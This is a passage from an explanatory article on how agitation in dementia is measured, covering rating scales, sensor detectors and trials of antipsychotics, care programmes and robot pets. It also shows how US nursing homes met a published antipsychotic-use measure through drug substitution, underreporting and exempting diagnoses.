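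The Neuropsychiatric Inventory (NPI) covers a wider range of symptoms. Its 12 domains are delusions, hallucinations, agitation, low mood, anxiety, apathy, irritability, euphoria, disinhibition, unusual motor behaviour, night-time disturbance, and changes in appetite or weight. A carer rates each symptom's frequency from 1 (less than once a week) to 4 (at least once a day) and its severity from 1 to 3. The interviewer multiplies the two, so each domain can score up to 12 and the total can reach 144. *Monetary costs of agitation in older adults with Alzheimer's disease* gives the usual threshold for a clinically significant symptom as a domain score above 3.

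A carer might rate the woman's agitation as daily and moderate, which scores 4 × 2 = 8 points. The carer might also count her pacing as unusual motor behaviour and rate it daily and mild, which adds 4 × 1 = 4. With no other symptoms, her NPI total would be 12.

### A resident who hit her aides

Care homes also keep their own records of difficult behaviour, which can influence decisions about drugs. The Gilmer Mirror's *Drugs Are Widely Used To Sedate Dementia Patients* (2026), a reprint of a KFF Health News investigation by Jordan Rau, describes a dispute over Marjorie Tingley, an 85-year-old in the dementia unit of Vista Grande Villa in Michigan. The facility, which wanted permission to sedate her, emailed her sons in December 2024 that she was a major safety threat. According to its behaviour logs, she had hit, kicked or elbowed aides on at least 10 days in the previous month as they tried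 to help her change her briefs, dress, bathe or use the toilet.

The drugs were antipsychotics, which in the US must carry a warning that they increase the risk of death in older people with dementia. Tingley's sons sometimes agreed to medication and sometimes resisted it. After altercations, administrators began calling 911, and she went to the emergency room four times before Vista Grande gave her a 30-day eviction notice. Vista Grande sent her there four more times while her family arranged a new placement. She died in January 2025, less than two weeks after she moved.

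Her son David told Rau that the staff "just wanted to have her drugged up" because that would make her easier to look after. The sons sued the facility and its then-director, alleging negligence, emotional distress and wrongful eviction. They also allege that the emergency-room trips were retaliation for disagreements about her care.

Vista Grande and the former director deny the allegations. In a legal filing, the facility described the drugs as "routine medication" and said it sent her to hospital because the family refused on-site treatment. A judge has dismissed the negligence claim on legal grounds. The remaining claims are due to go to trial in early 2027 if mediation fails.

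The aides had good reason to want the blows to stop, but a CMAI total might not have reflected the danger to them. If hitting and kicking were Tingley's only agitated behaviours and each occurred several times a week, her total would be 35 (27 + 4 + 4). The woman at the locked door, who hurts no one, scores 47. Cohen-Mansfield's separate criteria would identify Tingley's behaviour as aggressive.

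The timing of the blows in the log is more useful than their number. They all happened during intimate care, which suggests that Tingley may have been resisting something that frightened, embarrassed or hurt her. But aides are also within reach at those times, so an outburst with some other cause would be more likely to hit one of them. Staff could test these explanations by varying who helped her, how they approached her and when she bathed, and recording whether she still lashed out.

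### What agitation may express

According to the unmet-need account, agitation is often a response to a problem that the person can neither solve nor explain. They may be in pain, hungry, bored or lonely, or they may think a stranger is undressing them. The KFF Health News investigation likewise attributes some aggression to fear, especially when people no longer recognise their caregivers, and some to needs they cannot communicate any other way.

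On this view, a drug that stops the behaviour may do nothing about its cause. Undark's *Nursing Homes Overuse ‘Chemical Restraints’ on Dementia Patients* (2024) quotes a comparison of such treatment to "putting a sock in their mouth and tying them down". The comparison assumes that staff could have found a cause, so it fits a resident with an untreated toothache better than one whose distress continues after every reasonable check.

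The ambulance study gives examples of how a need can explain behaviour. When the driver asked an anxious woman about the book she was turning over and over, her mood and engagement value rose from −1 to +3 within ten minutes. She was visibly anxious for the first 35 minutes of the journey home, until the mapper talked to her. A man who had wet himself while waiting at the clinic kept touching his trousers during the journey and seemed distressed. An observer who had not seen the accident might have recorded only a repetitive movement.

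These episodes come from a study of 13 people, and anxiety sometimes passes without help. If agitation often reflects discomfort, residents with more challenging behaviour should also seem worse off. Clare and colleagues studied a larger group, in which staff did give such residents worse QUALID totals (a correlation of 0.36). But the same care worker supplied both ratings, and one QUALID item covers irritability and aggression, so some correlation would appear whatever caused the behaviour.

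A competing explanation is that dementia damages parts of the brain that regulate impulse control and perception. A man might hit an aide because he no longer restrains a flash of annoyance, or because he mistakes a towel for a threat. The unmet-need account still fits if he really is annoyed or afraid. It explains less easily why pain makes one resident shout and another go quiet, or why some people remain agitated after carers have tried everything they can think of.

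The account is hard to disprove because a defender can always suggest that carers missed the real need. Carers can test it more fairly by naming the suspected need in advance, meeting it, and seeing whether the behaviour declines. If the behaviour returns when the need does, the explanation becomes much more credible. Carers still have to rule out distraction, since a conversation about a book could calm someone who is in pain.

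Definitions of agitation treat such causes inconsistently. The CMAI manual's definition excludes behaviour that an outside observer judges to result directly from the person's needs or confusion, yet raters must count every listed behaviour without judging whether it has an explanation. Cesana and colleagues summarise an international consensus definition that requires signs of emotional distress and excludes agitation due solely to another medical condition. A man who shouts only because of a broken hip would not meet that definition, but his shouting would still raise his CMAI total.

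### Apathy and the lowest possible score

Apathy can lower an agitation count without any improvement in the person's life. *Poor Dissociation of Patient-Evaluated Apathy and Depressive Symptoms* reports that the NPI questions on apathy ask whether someone has lost interest or motivation, and whether they have become less spontaneous, affectionate or enthusiastic. But all 29 CMAI items are things a person does, so someone who does very little will do few of them.

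If the woman stopped going to the door, asking about her children and pushing away the aide's hand, her CMAI total would be 29, the best possible score, whether she felt at peace, had lost all initiative or had taken a sedative.

The NPI can distinguish some of these cases. If she became severely apathetic every day, she would score 4 × 3 = 12 for apathy. Her agitation and motor scores would fall from 8 and 4 to zero, so her NPI total would stay at 12. A researcher who looked only at the agitation score would see a complete recovery, while one who looked only at the total would see no change, so the domain scores need to appear side by side. The apathy score also depends on the carer noticing apathy, which nursing-home staff often miss.

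Apathy suppresses some kinds of agitation more than others. Walking to the door takes initiative, while pushing away a carer's hand is a reaction, so an apathetic resident could sit still for most of the day and still fight every bath. If a home's agitation counts fall because residents walk around less and make fewer requests, but they resist washing as much as before, apathy or sedation is a plausible explanation. Staff may instead have found better ways to keep residents occupied in the afternoons. Dementia Care Mapping could help distinguish the two, since a mapper would record withdrawal in the first case and activity in the second.

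### Sensors that learn from people's ratings

Staff cannot watch every resident all day, which makes automatic detection attractive. A wristband can record movement, a camera can record posture and gestures, and motion detectors can show when someone walks around at night. None of these devices measures agitation directly, so developers give a learning program sensor recordings with labels such as "agitated" or "calm", and the program finds patterns that separate them.

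*Wrist accelerometry for monitoring dementia agitation behaviour in clinical settings*, a review of research on motion-sensing wristbands, found that studies used CMAI and NPI ratings from carers as benchmarks for such labels. Two of the studies divided participants into high and low agitation at a CMAI total of 50. A program trained this way learns to recognise people with high totals over a fortnight, but not when an episode begins, because the label contains no times. It would also learn from any distortion in the totals. The woman behind the tray, with her total of 36, would be labelled as having low agitation.

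To detect episodes of agitation as they happen, developers need time-stamped labels from staff notes, a live observer or people who review video. They also need to report more than overall accuracy, because agitation takes up only a small part of most days. A 14-hour waking day contains 168 five-minute periods. Suppose a resident is agitated in four of them, and a detector correctly classifies 90% of agitated periods and 90% of calm ones. On average, it would flag about four agitated periods and 16 calm ones, so about four in five of its alerts would be false.

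| | Agitated periods | Calm periods |
|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 4 | 164 |
| Detector raises an alarm | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Detector stays silent | 0.4 | 147.6 |

The detector is 90% accurate, but about four out of five alarms are false. In a home with 30 such residents, staff would get nearly 500 false alarms a day and would probably start ignoring them. A device that never raised an alarm would be almost 98% accurate. Anyone judging a detector should therefore ask what share of episodes it catches, how many false alarms it raises per resident per day, and whether the developers tested it on people whose data they had not used in training. The last question matters because a program may learn one man's habitual movements and fail on the next resident.

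A more basic problem is that a detector can match its labels perfectly and still be wrong. Suppose residents of a home have 100 episodes of distress in a month, half by day and half by night. Day staff log 40 of their 50, but the smaller night team logs only 15. A detector that reproduced the log exactly would miss 45 of the 100 episodes, yet testing it against the same log would show no errors. The detector would also have learned to classify most signs of distress at night as calm.

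Staff omissions follow patterns because people record what they notice and what affects their work. Staff are likely to log a kick to an aide but may not log a woman crying quietly in her room. Some carers are also reluctant to report that a behaviour happens often, which Cohen-Mansfield attributes to fear of seeming to criticise the resident or their care. More sensors or a larger program will not correct these gaps if the labels stay the same. A program trained on a log like Vista Grande's could learn to detect a resident's resistance to care without learning anything about how the aide had approached her.

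Independent observation can expose some of these gaps. In the protocol for the EPIC trial, *Evaluating the effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of Dementia Care Mapping™*, researchers interview staff with the CMAI, and an independent observer also rates agitation in communal areas between 10 a.m. and 5 p.m. Such an observer could see the woman's four o'clock walk but not her morning wash. For the wash, developers would have to rely on the aide, who could record both the push and what happened just before it.

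## Does less agitation mean a better life? What trials found

An agitation count is a useful stand-in for wellbeing only if lowering it tends to make people's lives better. Trials can test this by giving one group a drug, a new kind of care or a robot, and comparing their agitation and quality of life with those of a group that didn't receive it. If the count is a good stand-in, quality of life should rise wherever agitation falls.

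### How much improvement to expect

People with more agitation do get worse proxy ratings, both in the English survey by Robertson and colleagues and in the North Wales study by Clare and colleagues. In the North Wales study, the correlation between challenging behaviour and worse QUALID totals was 0.36.

There is much less evidence on self-ratings. Hoe and colleagues found a correlation of 0.05, but in so few people that the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.28 to 0.37. The link with self-ratings in the Lewy body study may reflect low mood rather than agitation.

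These correlations give a rough idea of what a calming treatment could achieve. Suppose the figure of 0.36 is right and the whole link is causal, which is a generous assumption. A treatment that lowers agitation by 0.3 standard deviations, or about five CMAI points, would then raise proxy-rated quality of life by 0.3 × 0.36, or about 0.11 standard deviations, which is little more than one point on DEMQOL-Proxy. A trial would need about 1,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

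No trial described below is that large, so a calming treatment that shows no effect on quality of life may still have a small one. If quality of life rises by much more than 0.11 standard deviations, the treatment has probably either done more than calm people or changed how the raters see them.

### Brexpiprazole

In May 2023, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved brexpiprazole, an antipsychotic from Otsuka and Lundbeck, for agitation in Alzheimer's dementia. It was the first drug the agency had approved for this use. Whitaker's investigation for *The BMJ*, *How the FDA approved an antipsychotic*, describes the three placebo-controlled trials behind the decision.

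The review *Comparative Efficacy, Safety, Tolerability, and Effectiveness of Antipsychotics* also covers the first two trials, which lasted 12 weeks. One assigned 433 patients to a placebo or a fixed dose of 1 or 2 mg a day. The lower dose failed, and the higher one reduced the CMAI total by 3.8 points more than placebo. The other trial gave 270 patients a placebo or a flexible dose and found no significant difference. The FDA did not consider the 3.8-point difference "statistically persuasive" and recommended a third trial, in which the difference was 5.3 points after 12 weeks.

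In *Brexpiprazole for agitation in Alzheimer's disease*, Bakir, Sudo and Gobbo pooled three trials with 1,028 patients and estimated an average benefit of 3.0 CMAI points. The drug had no clear effect on total NPI scores or on clinicians' overall ratings of severity.

Two of the three trials that preceded approval also assessed quality of life, and neither found a benefit for patients or their caregivers. These results make a large improvement unlikely, but the trials were too small to rule out the slight improvement that a drop of a few points in agitation might bring.

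Critics and supporters disagree about whether such a small difference matters to patients. Critics point out that in 2021 an international group of researchers put the smallest clinically important difference on the CMAI at 17 points. The manufacturers apply a similar threshold to each patient's change in score. In *Sustained clinically meaningful response in patients with agitation associated with dementia* (2025), Brubaker, Wang and colleagues, all company employees, count a patient as having a meaningful response if the total falls by 20 points.

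An average difference of 5.3 points is compatible with either view. Every patient might have improved by 5.3 points more than on placebo, which few would notice. Or about a quarter might have improved by 20 points more while the rest gained nothing (0.265 × 20 = 5.3), which would be a real benefit for them. To tell these apart, researchers need to compare the share of patients who improve by 20 points on the drug with the share who do so on placebo, because some people improve without the drug.

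Caregivers may set a much lower threshold. *Defining a clinically meaningful within-patient change threshold for the Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory* cites evidence that caregivers value any reduction in agitation, as well as a change from physical to verbal aggression. If a man who used to hit people now shouted at them just as often, his CMAI total would stay the same despite that improvement. But caregivers are also judging what makes their own days easier, so their threshold does not establish what matters to the patient.

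The FDA called the improvement clinically meaningful, and its advisers voted nine to one that the data identified patients for whom the benefits outweighed the risks. Jess Fiedorowicz, a psychiatrist who voted yes, told Whitaker it was hard to tell whether the effect was large enough to be clinically important. Lon Schneider, a psychiatrist who has studied antipsychotics in dementia for decades, doubted the third trial's result. The drug had no effect at the US sites, which enrolled 44% of the patients, so the overall benefit came from a nine-point difference at sites in Europe, which Schneider called implausible.

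The harms are easier to agree on. Over 16 weeks, the risk of death was four times as high on brexpiprazole as on placebo. Only one person on placebo died, so the ratio is very uncertain, but the FDA judged the risk to be consistent with that of other antipsychotics and kept the boxed warning. Other concerns included urinary infections, cardiovascular events, insomnia and sleepiness. *Brexpiprazole treatment for agitation in Alzheimer's dementia* reports a later Japanese trial of 410 patients, in which adverse events led 25.5% of those on 2 mg to drop out, compared with 16.8% on placebo and 12.5% on 1 mg.

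Because sleepiness can also lower CMAI totals, sedation may account for some of the three-point benefit.

In April 2026, the FDA approved a second drug for the same use, a combination of dextromethorphan and bupropion that is not an antipsychotic. *Dextromethorphan and Bupropion (AUVELITY)*, an article in the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, describes the drug's benefits as marginal and advises against using it.

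### Older antipsychotics and CATIE-AD

Doctors had prescribed other antipsychotics for agitation long before 2023, with little evidence about how the drugs affected patients' lives. Ballard, Corbett and colleagues (2018) note in *Impact of person-centred care training and person-centred activities on quality of life* that none of the 18 randomized trials in two systematic reviews had measured quality of life.

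The US trial CATIE-AD measured quality of life. Researchers randomly assigned 421 outpatients with Alzheimer's disease to olanzapine, quetiapine, risperidone or a placebo. Olanzapine and risperidone reduced total NPI scores more than placebo did. But among patients still on their assigned treatment after 12 weeks, no drug had improved quality of life or everyday functioning compared with placebo, and people taking olanzapine functioned worse.

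That comparison left out everyone who had already stopped treatment, whether because of side effects or because it was not working, so randomization no longer fully protected it from bias. Even so, CATIE-AD is the clearest example of an antipsychotic reducing symptoms without any sign of a better life.

### Person-centred care in UK nursing homes

The WHELD programme tries to reduce agitation by changing what staff do. In each home, two care workers trained as "champions" and then taught their colleagues to look for the needs behind distress and to prompt doctors to review antipsychotics. Staff also learned to plan activities around each resident's interests and abilities, which for the woman at the door might mean peeling potatoes. The target was 60 minutes of activities a week per person.

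Ballard and colleagues randomly assigned 69 homes to the WHELD programme or usual care and had follow-up data on 553 of 847 residents after nine months. Compared with usual care, DEMQOL-Proxy scores improved by 2.5 points and CMAI totals by 4.3. These effects were almost the same size, at 0.24 and 0.23 standard deviations.

Agitation and quality of life improved together, but the fall in agitation alone probably doesn't explain the better ratings. With a correlation of 0.36, a fall in agitation of 0.23 standard deviations would raise quality of life by about 0.08 standard deviations, a third of the gain in the trial. The rest could come from the activities and friendlier care. The share of positive interactions between staff and residents rose by 19.7% more in the WHELD homes.

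It could also come from the raters. The interviewers did not know which homes had received WHELD, and the champions did not answer questions about residents. But the champions' colleagues answered those questions after their home had spent months trying to improve residents' lives. Scores for depression, pain and unmet needs did not improve.

The results by dementia severity also suggest that calm and quality of life do not always improve together. Positive numbers are better for DEMQOL-Proxy and negative numbers are better for the other two scales.

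| Severity of dementia | DEMQOL-Proxy | CMAI | NPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild to moderate | +1.1 | −4.6 | −3.1 |
| Moderately severe | +4.3 | −4.5 | −4.8 |
| Severe | −0.1 | −2.2 | −5.7 |

Agitation fell by about the same amount in the first two groups, but only people with moderately severe dementia had a significant gain in quality of life. In severe dementia, NPI scores fell the most and quality of life did not change. Ballard and colleagues added this analysis at the reviewers' request, and the smaller groups' results are imprecise, so the pattern may be partly chance. But conversation and activities may plausibly do less for people who can no longer follow them, and Ballard and colleagues acknowledge that WHELD relies largely on words.

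Care programmes can also cause harm. The WHELD homes recorded 30 falls as serious adverse events among 404 residents, compared with 14 among 443 in the other homes. More activity may have led to more falls, or staff may have reported them more carefully. The numbers of fractures were similar, at 15 and 13. There were 122 deaths in the WHELD group and 103 in the comparison group. The paper reports a relative risk of 1.08 and no significant difference, but the death rates calculated from the number of residents in each group give a ratio of 1.30, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

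During the COVID-19 pandemic, the researchers moved the training online. McDermid, Henley and colleagues tested this version for 16 weeks in 149 homes with 739 residents (*Impact of the iWHELD digital person‐centered care program on quality of life*, 2023). Staff in homes that received the training rated residents' overall quality of life 5 points higher on a 100-point scale than staff in the comparison homes did (0.15 standard deviations). A second questionnaire, the EQ-5D, showed a similar gain. Use of antipsychotics and other psychotropic drugs fell, and agitation did not get worse.

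iWHELD therefore succeeded in lowering drug use and raising quality-of-life ratings, but it did not reduce agitation overall. An evaluator who looked only at agitation would have concluded that the programme had no effect.

### Stopping antipsychotics, with and without company

An earlier WHELD trial, reported by Ballard, Orrell and colleagues in *Impact of antipsychotic review and non-pharmacological intervention on health-related quality of life*, tested the parts of the programme separately. All 16 homes, with 277 residents, received training in person-centred care. The researchers randomly assigned eight homes to antipsychotic review, eight to extra social interaction and eight to exercise, and a home could be assigned more than one.

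In the review homes, doctors and staff received guidance on when antipsychotics are justified, and each resident's own doctor decided whether to continue them. Antipsychotic use halved. Quality of life, measured by DEMQOL-Proxy, was 4.5 points lower than in homes without the review, although the researchers had expected it to improve. The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 9.3 points to a gain of 0.2, so the overall difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but scores were significantly lower for the questions on negative emotion and on appearance.

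Social interaction raised scores by 6.0 points. Homes that received both social interaction and the review scored 1.2 points higher than homes that received neither, a difference that could easily be chance. The separate effects add up to almost the same figure (6.0 − 4.5 = 1.5), which suggests that social interaction made up for the loss from the review by improving other parts of residents' lives, rather than preventing that loss.

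The drugs may have been making life better for some residents. Three of those who stopped had marked symptoms beforehand, and their NPI totals then rose by more than 20 points on average. But withdrawal can hardly account for the whole result, because only ten people in the review homes stopped taking an antipsychotic, and the quality-of-life analysis covered 105 residents of those homes. For ten people to lower the average by 4.5 points, each would have had to lose about 48 points on a scale that spans 93.

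Other residents' ratings must therefore have fallen too, unless much of the difference was due to chance, which is quite possible with so few homes. One distressed resident can upset everyone in a lounge and take up staff time. Care workers who expected trouble after the review may also have rated everyone lower. Ballard and colleagues warn that DEMQOL-Proxy relies on observed behaviour, so a change in behaviour may alter the score directly.

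The results for social interaction count against using calm as a stand-in for quality of life. Agitation scores on the CMAI were about 5 points higher with the extra interaction than without it, although this difference was not significant. In homes without antipsychotic review, total NPI scores were significantly worse with social interaction, by 5.5 points. A robot choosing between these programmes by symptom scores would have rejected social interaction, even though it raised quality-of-life ratings the most.

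Those ratings also call for caution. Half of the 6-point gain came from questions about memory and thinking, and almost none from questions about positive or negative emotion. Exercise, by contrast, improved positive emotion and NPI scores but not the DEMQOL-Proxy total.

Deaths are less open to interpretation than a proxy's rating. After adjustment for differences between residents, 35% died in homes with neither review nor social interaction, 28% in homes with review alone and 19% in homes with both. A trial of 16 homes is too small to estimate these rates precisely, but they are a reason not to treat the quality-of-life result as an argument for keeping everyone on antipsychotics.

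### A robot seal and a plush one

PARO is a robotic baby seal with soft fur, a moving head and tail, and sensors that let it respond to touch and voices. In its largest trial, Wendy Moyle and colleagues randomly assigned 28 care facilities in Queensland, Australia, with 415 residents, to three groups. One group had PARO for 15 minutes three times a week over ten weeks. Another had the same seal with its robotic features switched off, and the third had usual care.

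Because the trial included a plush seal, it can separate the effect of PARO's robotics from the effect of having something soft to hold. Researchers who coded video of the residents saw more pleasure and less agitation with PARO than with usual care, but CMAI ratings showed no difference between the groups. PARO did better than the plush seal only on engagement, with residents looking at it and talking to it more.

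An engineer who counted glances and words would conclude that the robot was much better than the toy, while one who used the CMAI would conclude that neither had any effect. The trial did not use a quality-of-life questionnaire to decide between these conclusions.

The review *How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents* combined Moyle's trial with one by Jøranson and colleagues. Agitation was 0.32 standard deviations lower with PARO than with usual care, similar to the effect of WHELD. PARO had no effect on depression in the four studies the review pooled for it. A scoping review, *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people*, describes research in which people with less agitation and milder cognitive impairment gained more from PARO, so it may do less for the residents whom staff most want to calm.

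A few small PARO studies measured quality of life. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* lists one that compared nine people who had PARO with nine who joined a reading group. Quality of life and pleasure increased with the robot, and so did wandering, which would raise an agitation count. A study with 17 people in each group found no main effect on QoL-AD or on staff ratings of quality of life. The scoping review describes a third study, in which people with severe dementia who took part in group sessions with PARO kept a stable quality of life and used less psychotropic medication. These studies are too small and varied to establish whether PARO improves quality of life.

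The more recent *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* tested sessions without health professionals leading them. Researchers randomly assigned six group homes to one or three sessions a week for a month and analysed 85 residents. With three sessions a week, caregiver-reported burden fell by 3.3 points. The severity of residents' symptoms fell by 2.0 points, which was not significant. Every home had the robot, so the trial cannot show how using PARO compares with having no robot.

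The clearest benefit in that trial went to the carers rather than the residents, as in the example of the daughter whose evenings became easier.

### Cheaper cats and dogs

Joy for All robotic cats and dogs are much cheaper than PARO, which costs about £5,000. *Implementing Affordable Socially Assistive Pet Robots in Care Homes*, by Bradwell, Edwards and colleagues, describes a trial of them in eight care homes in Cornwall, England. Four homes each received a cat and a dog in January 2020, and the other four carried on as usual. Staff could use the pets however they liked, and some residents kept one all day and night.

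Over four months, total NPI scores fell by 9.6 points in the homes with pets and rose by 2.8 in the others. The agitation score fell by 2.4 points in the homes with pets and by 1.0 in the others, a difference that was not significant, but anxiety, depression and apathy improved significantly. The improvement in apathy makes it less likely that any calm came from withdrawal.

However, the staff who gave these ratings knew which homes had the pets and often handed out the pets themselves, in many cases to calm an anxious or agitated resident. Staff reported a positive effect on 46 of the 54 residents who used them. Bradwell and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of blinding could explain the improvements. The researchers had also planned to ask residents about loneliness, but too few answered for an analysis. The trial had no quality-of-life scale, so nearly all the evidence that residents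 felt better comes from staff.

Deaths further complicate the comparison, because the analysis covered only the survivors, who may have differed from those who died. Fifteen of the 41 participants in the homes with robot pets died before the follow-up, compared with five of 42 in the other homes. The trial overlapped with the first wave of COVID-19, and with only four homes in each group, an outbreak in one or two could produce a gap like this. The researchers' enquiries suggested that the deaths were unrelated to the robots, though they noted that any shared object can carry infection.

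### The results side by side

In the table, each change is relative to placebo or to homes without the intervention.

| Intervention | Agitation | Quality of life | Who rated quality of life | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brexpiprazole | 3.8 and 5.3 CMAI points lower in two trials; no significant effect in a third | No benefit in the two trials that assessed it | Unclear | More deaths, sleepiness, infections |
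| Older antipsychotics (CATIE-AD) | Total symptoms lower with olanzapine and risperidone | No benefit | Caregivers | Worse functioning with olanzapine |
| WHELD, 69 homes | 4.3 CMAI points lower | 2.5 points higher | Proxies | More serious falls |
| iWHELD, 149 homes | No overall change | 5 points higher out of 100 | Staff | Not compared here |
| Antipsychotic review | No significant change | 4.5 points lower, narrowly missing significance | Proxies | Worse NPI scores without social interaction |
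| Social interaction | No significant change | 6.0 points higher | Proxies | Worse NPI scores without antipsychotic review |
| PARO, Australian trial | Lower on video than with usual care; no difference on the CMAI | Not measured | – | Not compared here |
| Joy for All pets | No significant change | Not measured | – | More deaths, probably unrelated |

Agitation fell and quality of life rose together only in the larger WHELD trial, where the change in care may have caused both. The two largest quality-of-life gains in the earlier trial and iWHELD came without any reduction in agitation. The antipsychotics reduced symptoms with no detectable gain in quality of life, though the drug trials could have missed a small one.

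Robot trials mostly lack this comparison. The biggest PARO trial and the Joy for All trial can show whether residents seemed calmer or more engaged, but not whether they considered their lives better. The gains in quality of life in WHELD also all came from ratings by someone other than the resident. Many residents in these trials had dementia too severe for an interview, but others could have answered questions about their own lives. Without their answers, nobody can tell how much of the improvement residents would have recognised.

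## What happened when a US nursing-home measure became a target

Since 2012, the US government has published the share of each nursing home's residents who take antipsychotics, whereas in the trials nobody's public rating depended on how the residents scored. The national figure has since fallen by about two-fifths, but inspectors have found homes that lowered their own figure without taking residents off the drugs.

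### The measure and the headline result

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) regulates US nursing homes and runs Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. Its measure is the percentage of long-stay residents (those in a home for more than 100 days) who receive an antipsychotic. The measure leaves out residents with schizophrenia, Huntington's disease or Tourette's syndrome, because the drugs may be appropriate for them. Until January 2026, all the data came from the Minimum Data Set, an assessment that staff complete for each resident at least once a quarter. The assessment records antipsychotics received in the past seven days.

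CMS began publishing each home's figure for antipsychotic use in July 2012 (Lucas, Bowblis and colleagues, 2019, *Public Reporting of NH Antipsychotic Use*). This was part of the National Partnership to Improve Dementia Care, a campaign that also trained staff and promoted care without drugs. In 2015, CMS added the figure to the one-to-five-star ratings that help families choose a home. From then on, a lower figure could improve a home's rating whether or not it helped the residents.

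The figure measures treatment rather than wellbeing. A home could stop every antipsychotic and still leave its residents bored, frightened or in pain. In one of the British trials, antipsychotic use halved but quality of life did not improve. The episode is still informative because people optimized a published number about dementia care for more than a decade, and researchers can check that number against other records.

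CMS's *National Partnership to Improve Dementia Care in Nursing Homes* reports that the share of long-stay residents receiving an antipsychotic fell from 23.9% in the last quarter of 2011 to 14.2% in the second quarter of 2025, a drop of 40.6%. The share had already fallen to 14.1% in 2020, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Brown Study Challenges Common Perceptions of Antipsychotic Use in Nursing Homes*.

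The star ratings cannot explain all of the decline in antipsychotic use. Fashaw, Shireman and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Changing the CMS Nursing Home Compare 5-Star Ratings*, tracked about a million residents with dementia per quarter from 2013 to 2016. Antipsychotic use was already falling among Black, White and Hispanic residents before the ratings changed in 2015, and it fell again in the first quarter of the new ratings. But these data also came from the homes' own assessments.

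The published figure is hard to interpret on its own. In a hypothetical home with 100 long-stay residents, 24 take an antipsychotic. Four of those 24 have schizophrenia and are excluded from the measure, so the published figure is 20 out of 96, or 20.8%.

| What the home does | Residents taking an antipsychotic | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 | 20 of 96 (20.8%) |
| Takes ten residents off the drug and deals with what was upsetting them | 14 | 10 of 96 (10.4%) |
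| Moves ten residents to a different sedating drug | 14 | 10 of 96 (10.4%) |
| Adds a false schizophrenia diagnosis for ten residents | 24 | 10 of 86 (11.6%) |
| Leaves the drug off ten residents' assessments | 24 | 10 of 96 (10.4%) |

Only the ten residents in the second row are likely to be better off, but all four changes roughly halve the figure.

### Switching to other drugs

The most detailed evidence on substitution comes from nursing homes for military veterans, which were under similar pressure to reduce antipsychotics. University of Michigan IHPI's *Good news, bad news on risky medication use in nursing homes* describes Lauren Gerlach and colleagues' study of more than 35,700 residents between 2009 and 2018. Over that period, the share of veterans with dementia who took an antipsychotic or a benzodiazepine, a type of anti-anxiety drug, fell by about 6 percentage points, from a third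 to just over a quarter.

Over the same period, the share taking an antiepileptic or mood-stabilizing drug rose by 17 points, to more than 40%. Most of the increase came from gabapentin, an epilepsy drug that doctors often prescribe for pain. There is little evidence that it helps with behaviour in dementia. Antidepressant and opioid prescribing also rose.

The increase was almost three times as large as the fall, so doctors cannot simply have been replacing one drug with another. Some veterans may have received gabapentin because they were in pain. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow people who stopped an antipsychotic and find out what they took next and why.

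There are signs of the same shift outside the veterans' homes. *Prescribing Trends and Associated Outcomes of Antiepileptic Drugs and Other Psychotropic Medications*, a research protocol, cites data suggesting that nursing homes increased their use of mood-stabilizing antiepileptics, which CMS does not monitor. If a home switched all its residents from antipsychotics to the antiepileptic gabapentin, its published antipsychotic figure would be zero. In 2022, the health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG), an independent watchdog, looked at all psychotropic drugs, including antiepileptics, and found that about 80% of long-stay residents had a prescription for at least one. Skilled Nursing News' *Remaining ‘High and Unchanged’ For A Decade, OIG Report Slams Nursing Home* (2022) reported that overall use had not changed in ten years.

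### Drugs missing from the assessments

The second weakness was that homes supplied the data on which CMS rated them. HHS OIG's 2021 report, *CMS Could Improve the Data It Uses to Monitor Antipsychotic Drugs*, compared the homes' assessments with Medicare claims, the bills that pharmacies and doctors submit for payment. According to the Center for Medicare Advocacy, 249,135 long-stay residents had a claim for an antipsychotic in 2018, and for 12,091 of them (5%) no assessment recorded the drug.

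Chen and Grabowski (2023), in *Nursing homes underreport antipsychotic use but overreport diagnoses qualifying for appropriate use*, found a larger gap. They checked 238,778 residents' records from 2018 and 2019, quarter by quarter. The assessments captured 87.8% of the antipsychotic use that appeared in claims.

Much of this gap may be innocent. If a resident takes an antipsychotic for two weeks between assessments, an accurate assessment of the past seven days will miss it. Some assessments also recorded use that the claims did not. In total, assessments showed antipsychotic use in 216,385 of the quarterly records and claims showed it in 211,745, whereas widespread hiding should have made the assessment total lower than the claims total.

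But Chen and Grabowski also cite earlier work in which homes underreported antipsychotic use by about one percentage point per quarter, and this gap grew after 2012. The timing is consistent with homes responding to publication, though the gap is small compared with a fall of almost ten points.

### The dispute over diagnoses

Schizophrenia usually appears in the teens or early adulthood, so a new diagnosis in an 85-year-old with dementia needs explaining. Chen and Grabowski found support in the previous year's claims for only 54.8% of the quarterly records in which a home had reported schizophrenia. The 2021 watchdog report found no supporting claim for about 30% of 98,227 residents with a reported diagnosis.

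A missing claim does not prove that a diagnosis is false. A woman who has had schizophrenia for 50 years may go a year without a doctor billing for it, and data from private Medicare plans are incomplete. Still, the unsupported diagnoses kept a considerable share of antipsychotic use out of the measure. Where both the homes' assessments and the claims showed antipsychotic use, the assessments exempted 37% of it, and more than 40% of that exempt use had no matching diagnosis in claims.

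Theresa Shireman and colleagues (2024) examined whether publication and the star ratings caused homes to add diagnoses. They studied newly admitted long-stay residents with dementia in about 13,000 homes from 2009 to 2018, using an interrupted time series, which estimates the trend before a policy and tests whether the level or slope changes afterwards. The share of residents with an exempting diagnosis rose from 2.2% to a peak of 2.9%, but neither the 2012 campaign nor the 2015 ratings change was associated with an overall increase in new diagnoses, according to Michigan Medicine's *Antipsychotic Use in Nursing Homes*.

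Shireman told McKnight's Senior Living that homes "did not resort to 'making up' diagnoses" for residents with dementia. Diagnoses did rise slightly in for-profit homes after the 2012 campaign, but fell in non-profit ones.

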